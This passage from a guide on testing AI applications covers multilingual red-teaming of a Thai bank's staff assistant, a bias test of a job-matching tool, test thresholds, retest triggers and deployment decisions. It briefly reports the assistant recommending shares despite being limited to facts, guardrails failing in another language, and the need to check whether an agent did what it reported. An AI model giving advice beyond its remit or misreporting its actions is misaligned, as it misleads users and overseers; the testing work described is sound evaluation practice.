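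*Jingjai* describes an assistant that answers staff questions about insurance and benefits at the technology arm of KASIKORNBANK, a Thai bank. The testing firm Vulcan ran 1,276 attacks, which combined 11 dangers, 29 techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters. Attacks in Thai worked slightly more often than attacks in English. Attacks in Thai written in Latin letters worked less often, which at first looked like a strength, but this was only because the assistant did not fully understand them.

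A crash can look like a refusal, as *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* points out about a tool that tells job seekers how well they suit a vacancy. Testers should therefore check that an application can do ordinary tasks in each language before counting its refusals as evidence of safety.

The Thai assistant also named shares to buy when a tester asked in Thai, although it was supposed to give facts, not advice. Testing only in English might have missed this.

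The account of the job-matching test is unusually clear about what the testers left out. The testing firm AIDX created about 5,000 profiles to check whether the tool treated people differently because of their race, gender, language, education or past employers. The test did not cover age, marital status or disability, and the invented candidates came from only three industries. Someone who heard only that AIDX had tested the tool for bias might assume the test covered age too.

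### A guide to testing applications

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, adapts IMDA's method. Testers begin by asking what the application can do, how it might fail, and what would happen if its guardrails failed too. They then build a test environment that resembles real use, with the same tools and filters but no connection that could disturb live systems. The environment should include the application's memory. For example, if a hospital's assistant remembers earlier conversations, a test that starts afresh each time will miss cases where it mixes up two patients.

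The institute suggests choosing test cases by listing all the relevant topics and variations and then picking some from each. Testers should measure both the result and how the application reached it, including whether an agent did what it reported doing. They should then break the scores down by category to see where the application fails, and read its logs to find out why.

They also have to decide what result is good enough. The institute suggests two kinds of threshold: failures the organisation will not tolerate, and comparisons with a baseline.

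### Failures never tolerated

Some failures are unacceptable however well the application performs otherwise. For the hospital, one might be a summary that reports no allergies when the record lists one. The institute says that if testers see such a failure, the organisation must address it and retest until it is resolved.

The trouble with this rule is that a smaller test is easier to pass. Suppose a tool makes the mistake once in 200 summaries. It has a 78 per cent chance of getting through 50 cases without a mistake, but less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 1,000. Repeated testing makes the problem worse. If the supplier's repairs achieve nothing and it tries again with 50 new cases each time, its chance of a clean result within three attempts is

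1 − (1 − 0.78)^3 ≈ 0.99.

The hospital should therefore set the number of test cases in advance. After a failure, it should find the cause and add cases designed to trigger the same mistake, instead of accepting a second run without failures.

### Comparisons with a baseline

The baseline might be the application's previous version, a similar product or people doing the same job. Comparing against a baseline suits errors that no tool can avoid entirely, but a tool can beat a poor baseline and still be dangerous. In the earlier example, the bank's analysts wrongly closed a fifth of the suspicious alerts, so a tool that wrongly closed a sixth of them would pass.

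Small increases in error rate can also compound across updates. Suppose the hospital accepts any update with an error rate up to a tenth higher than the previous version's, to allow for chance. After eight updates, the rate could have more than doubled, since 1.1^8 ≈ 2.14. The hospital can prevent this by comparing each update with the version it first approved.

The same drift could happen with dangerous abilities. If developers ask only whether a new model is much more dangerous than those already available, as Reflection did in its trial of Beam, each release may look acceptable while the total danger keeps growing.

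Comparing two versions also requires many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1 per cent and 2 per cent, the hospital would need about 2,300 cases for each version if it tested them on different records.

An organisation can reduce these problems by combining a comparison with a fixed maximum. It can also use grades instead of a single pass mark. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes an index that rates each quality on five levels. Grades give managers more information, but someone still has to decide which grade is good enough for launch.

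### A procedure for three organisations

A developer, a hospital and a bank can all choose the scope of their tests in seven steps.

1. State the decision that the test will inform. If no result could change the decision, there is no reason to run the test.
2. Set limits on the use. Every group of users, language or type of document that the organisation excludes is one less to test.
3. Rank the possible failures by severity, and then by likelihood.
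4. List the evidence already available from the developer, the supplier and other users, and note how closely each test matches the planned use.
5. Spend new tests on the largest gap between that evidence and what the decision requires.
6. Set the thresholds before seeing any results, and name the person who will apply them.
7. List the events that will require another test.

The table shows what the three plans might contain. The numbers are illustrations, not recommendations.

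| | Developer releasing a model | Hospital with a summarising tool | Bank with a compliance tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Release the model to everyone, to vetted organisations or to nobody | Let clinicians read a summary before they open the record | Let the tool recommend closing alerts |
| **Limits on use** | Who gets access, which tools the model can use, and whether its weights are public | Adult outpatients with typed records | Alerts about cash deposits, with an analyst approving every closure |
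| **Object tested** | The model with and without safeguards, then the finished product | The whole tool, then clinicians using it | The whole tool, then analysts using it |
| **Data** | A wide range of tasks, plus difficult ones for a few severe dangers | 3,000 of its own records, one per patient, and 100 summaries with planted errors | 300 suspicious alerts, 700 innocent ones, and planted alerts for analysts |
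| **Testers** | Its own staff and outside specialists | Clinicians who did not choose the tool | Investigators from outside the team that built it |
| **Tools** | Automatic scoring, red-teaming and trials with people | Expert review, with a model judge to find more examples of errors | Expert review without seeing the tool's decision, and checks that change one detail |
| **Thresholds** | A list of dangerous tasks that rule out public release if the model can do them or help a novice do them | No missing allergies in 3,000 summaries, and clinicians miss fewer important facts than with the record alone | No invented evidence in 1,000 explanations, fewer wrong closures than analysts make alone, and at most 20 per cent of innocent alerts escalated |
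| **Retest after** | Further training, new tools, weaker filters, wider access or a better way to draw out abilities | A new model, new instructions, a new clinic, or 11 serious errors in four weeks of checks | A new model, a new type of alert, a new laundering method, or too many suspicious alerts among closed ones |

Severity comes before likelihood because a rare fault can do much more harm than a common one. Suppose a hospital produces 200,000 summaries a year. A fault that kills a patient once in 100,000 summaries would kill two people a year, while a fault that wastes a minute in one summary out of ten would waste about 330 hours. The bank should likewise rank terrorist financing above tax fraud. The developer often cannot estimate likelihood because it does not know how many people will try to misuse its model.

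### Finding the largest gap

The largest gap may be in what the organisation knows about its staff. Suppose the hospital has found that 2 per cent of summaries, or 4,000 a year, contain a serious error, but does not know how many of these errors its clinicians catch. Anywhere from none to all 4,000 could mislead someone. Checking thousands more summaries would give a more precise error rate but would not show how many errors the clinicians miss.

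The hospital would learn more from the test with planted errors. If clinicians missed 30 of the 100, it could estimate that between about 900 and 1,600 summaries a year would mislead a clinician. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones and that many clinicians take the test, since one careless reader could distort the result.

The bank may already have a supplier's test like Resaro's, which measures how accurately the tool reports facts. More invented alerts would add little to that test. The bank has no evidence about wrongly closed alerts, so its investigators should spend their time collecting 300 real suspicious alerts.

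If a model gets full marks on written biology questions, its developer would learn more by having specialists test it with its filters off, or by having novices use it for realistic work, than by asking it more questions.

### Deciding when to test again

Seemingly minor changes to an application can affect its safety. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper on testing applications, cites research in which small changes to a model's standing instructions, or just to their length, made it less safe. AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025) reports that guardrails that worked in English could fail in Chinese. It also reports that the application's search step made its answers more accurate but gave it more confidential material to leak. An organisation should therefore retest when it adds a language or a collection of documents, even if the model stays the same.

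A guardrail also needs testing when an organisation moves it to another application. The AI Verify Foundation says one lesson from the sandbox is that organisations cannot simply copy guardrails from one context to another.

Some changes don't require the full test. A small change to the instructions might need only the hospital's fixed set of old cases and a few new ones, while a new model or a new purpose would justify starting again. Reusing test material saves time. AIDX spent 40 working days on the job-matching tool, 15 of them developing and organising test data, much of which could be reused in later tests.

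Some triggers for retesting should come from monitoring. Suppose a hospital's clinicians check 60 random summaries a week and normally find serious errors in 2 per cent of them, or about five every four weeks. The hospital could retest if they find 11 or more in four weeks. If the error rate stayed at 2 per cent, chance would produce that many about once in eight years. If the rate rose to 5 per cent, the hospital would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching 11 in any four-week period.

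A developer may even need to retest a model that has not changed, if outsiders find a better way to prompt it.

### When to narrow the use or not deploy

An application can do well on most cases and still be unfit for use. EMJ's *Antibiotic Chatbot Shows Promise but Safety Gaps Remain* reports on a chatbot that uses a hospital's own guidelines to advise doctors on antibiotics. The chatbot gave accurate recommendations but also made errors that could affect patients' care, and the study concluded that it was not yet safe for routine clinical use. Limiting such a chatbot to routine cases, where it was most accurate, would work only if doctors could recognise those cases before asking it.

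Narrowing the use is the right choice when staff or software can identify the cause of the failures in advance, such as handwritten letters. But an organisation can fool itself by dropping every group in which the tool failed. Suppose the hospital tests 50 records from each of ten clinics, and the tool's true failure rate is 2 per cent in every clinic. Each clinic has a 36 per cent chance of showing no failures, so three or four will probably show none by chance. If the hospital launched the tool only in those clinics, it would still have a 2 per cent failure rate there. The hospital should look for a reason why the tool would work better in some clinics, and then confirm it with new records.

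An organisation can also limit what its application does. If the bank's tool closes too many suspicious alerts, the bank could turn off its recommendations and keep its summaries of the evidence, which is close to how FinMate works. Investigators would save less time, but the tool would no longer encourage them to close an alert. The bank would still have to check that the summaries included the suspicious details. A developer can similarly offer a model only to organisations it has vetted, or withhold dangerous tools from the model.

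The organisation should not deploy the application if no change in design or supervision would prevent a possible severe failure and nobody can test enough cases to show that the failure is rare enough. It also should not deploy a tool that takes more time to use safely than it saves. Logs for Stanford's MedAgentBrief showed a saving of at most three minutes per summary. A hospital would lose time with a tool that saved that much but needed five extra minutes of checking.

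### Testing with few resources

Small organisations can begin with a small sample, as Singapore AISI recommends, and add cases as they learn where the tool fails. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Samples of this size are large enough to expose a bad tool but too small to show that a good one is safe. If a tool fails on one case in ten, a test of 50 cases has a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one failure, but if all 50 pass, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

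A clinic with three doctors could start with 50 of its own records. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take about 17 hours. If the results were good, the doctors could start using the tool while still opening every patient's record and checking ten summaries a week in full. After six months they would have checked another 260. If they had still found no serious failures and the tool had not changed, they could rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent. They might then check fewer summaries in full, but they would have no basis for trusting the tool without opening the record.

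An organisation with nobody to run tests can hire a specialist. The AI Verify Foundation has started to accredit testing firms and announced the first batch. It does not require them all to use the same tests, so two firms may examine the same tool in different ways. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red-teaming that should make results easier to compare, according to Enterprise Singapore.

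According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months and concerns the tester's competence. It does not guarantee that an application is safe. The firm tests the current version of the application for an agreed list of risks. If the supplier updates the model a week later, or the clinic connects the tool to its record system, the clinic will need to test it again.
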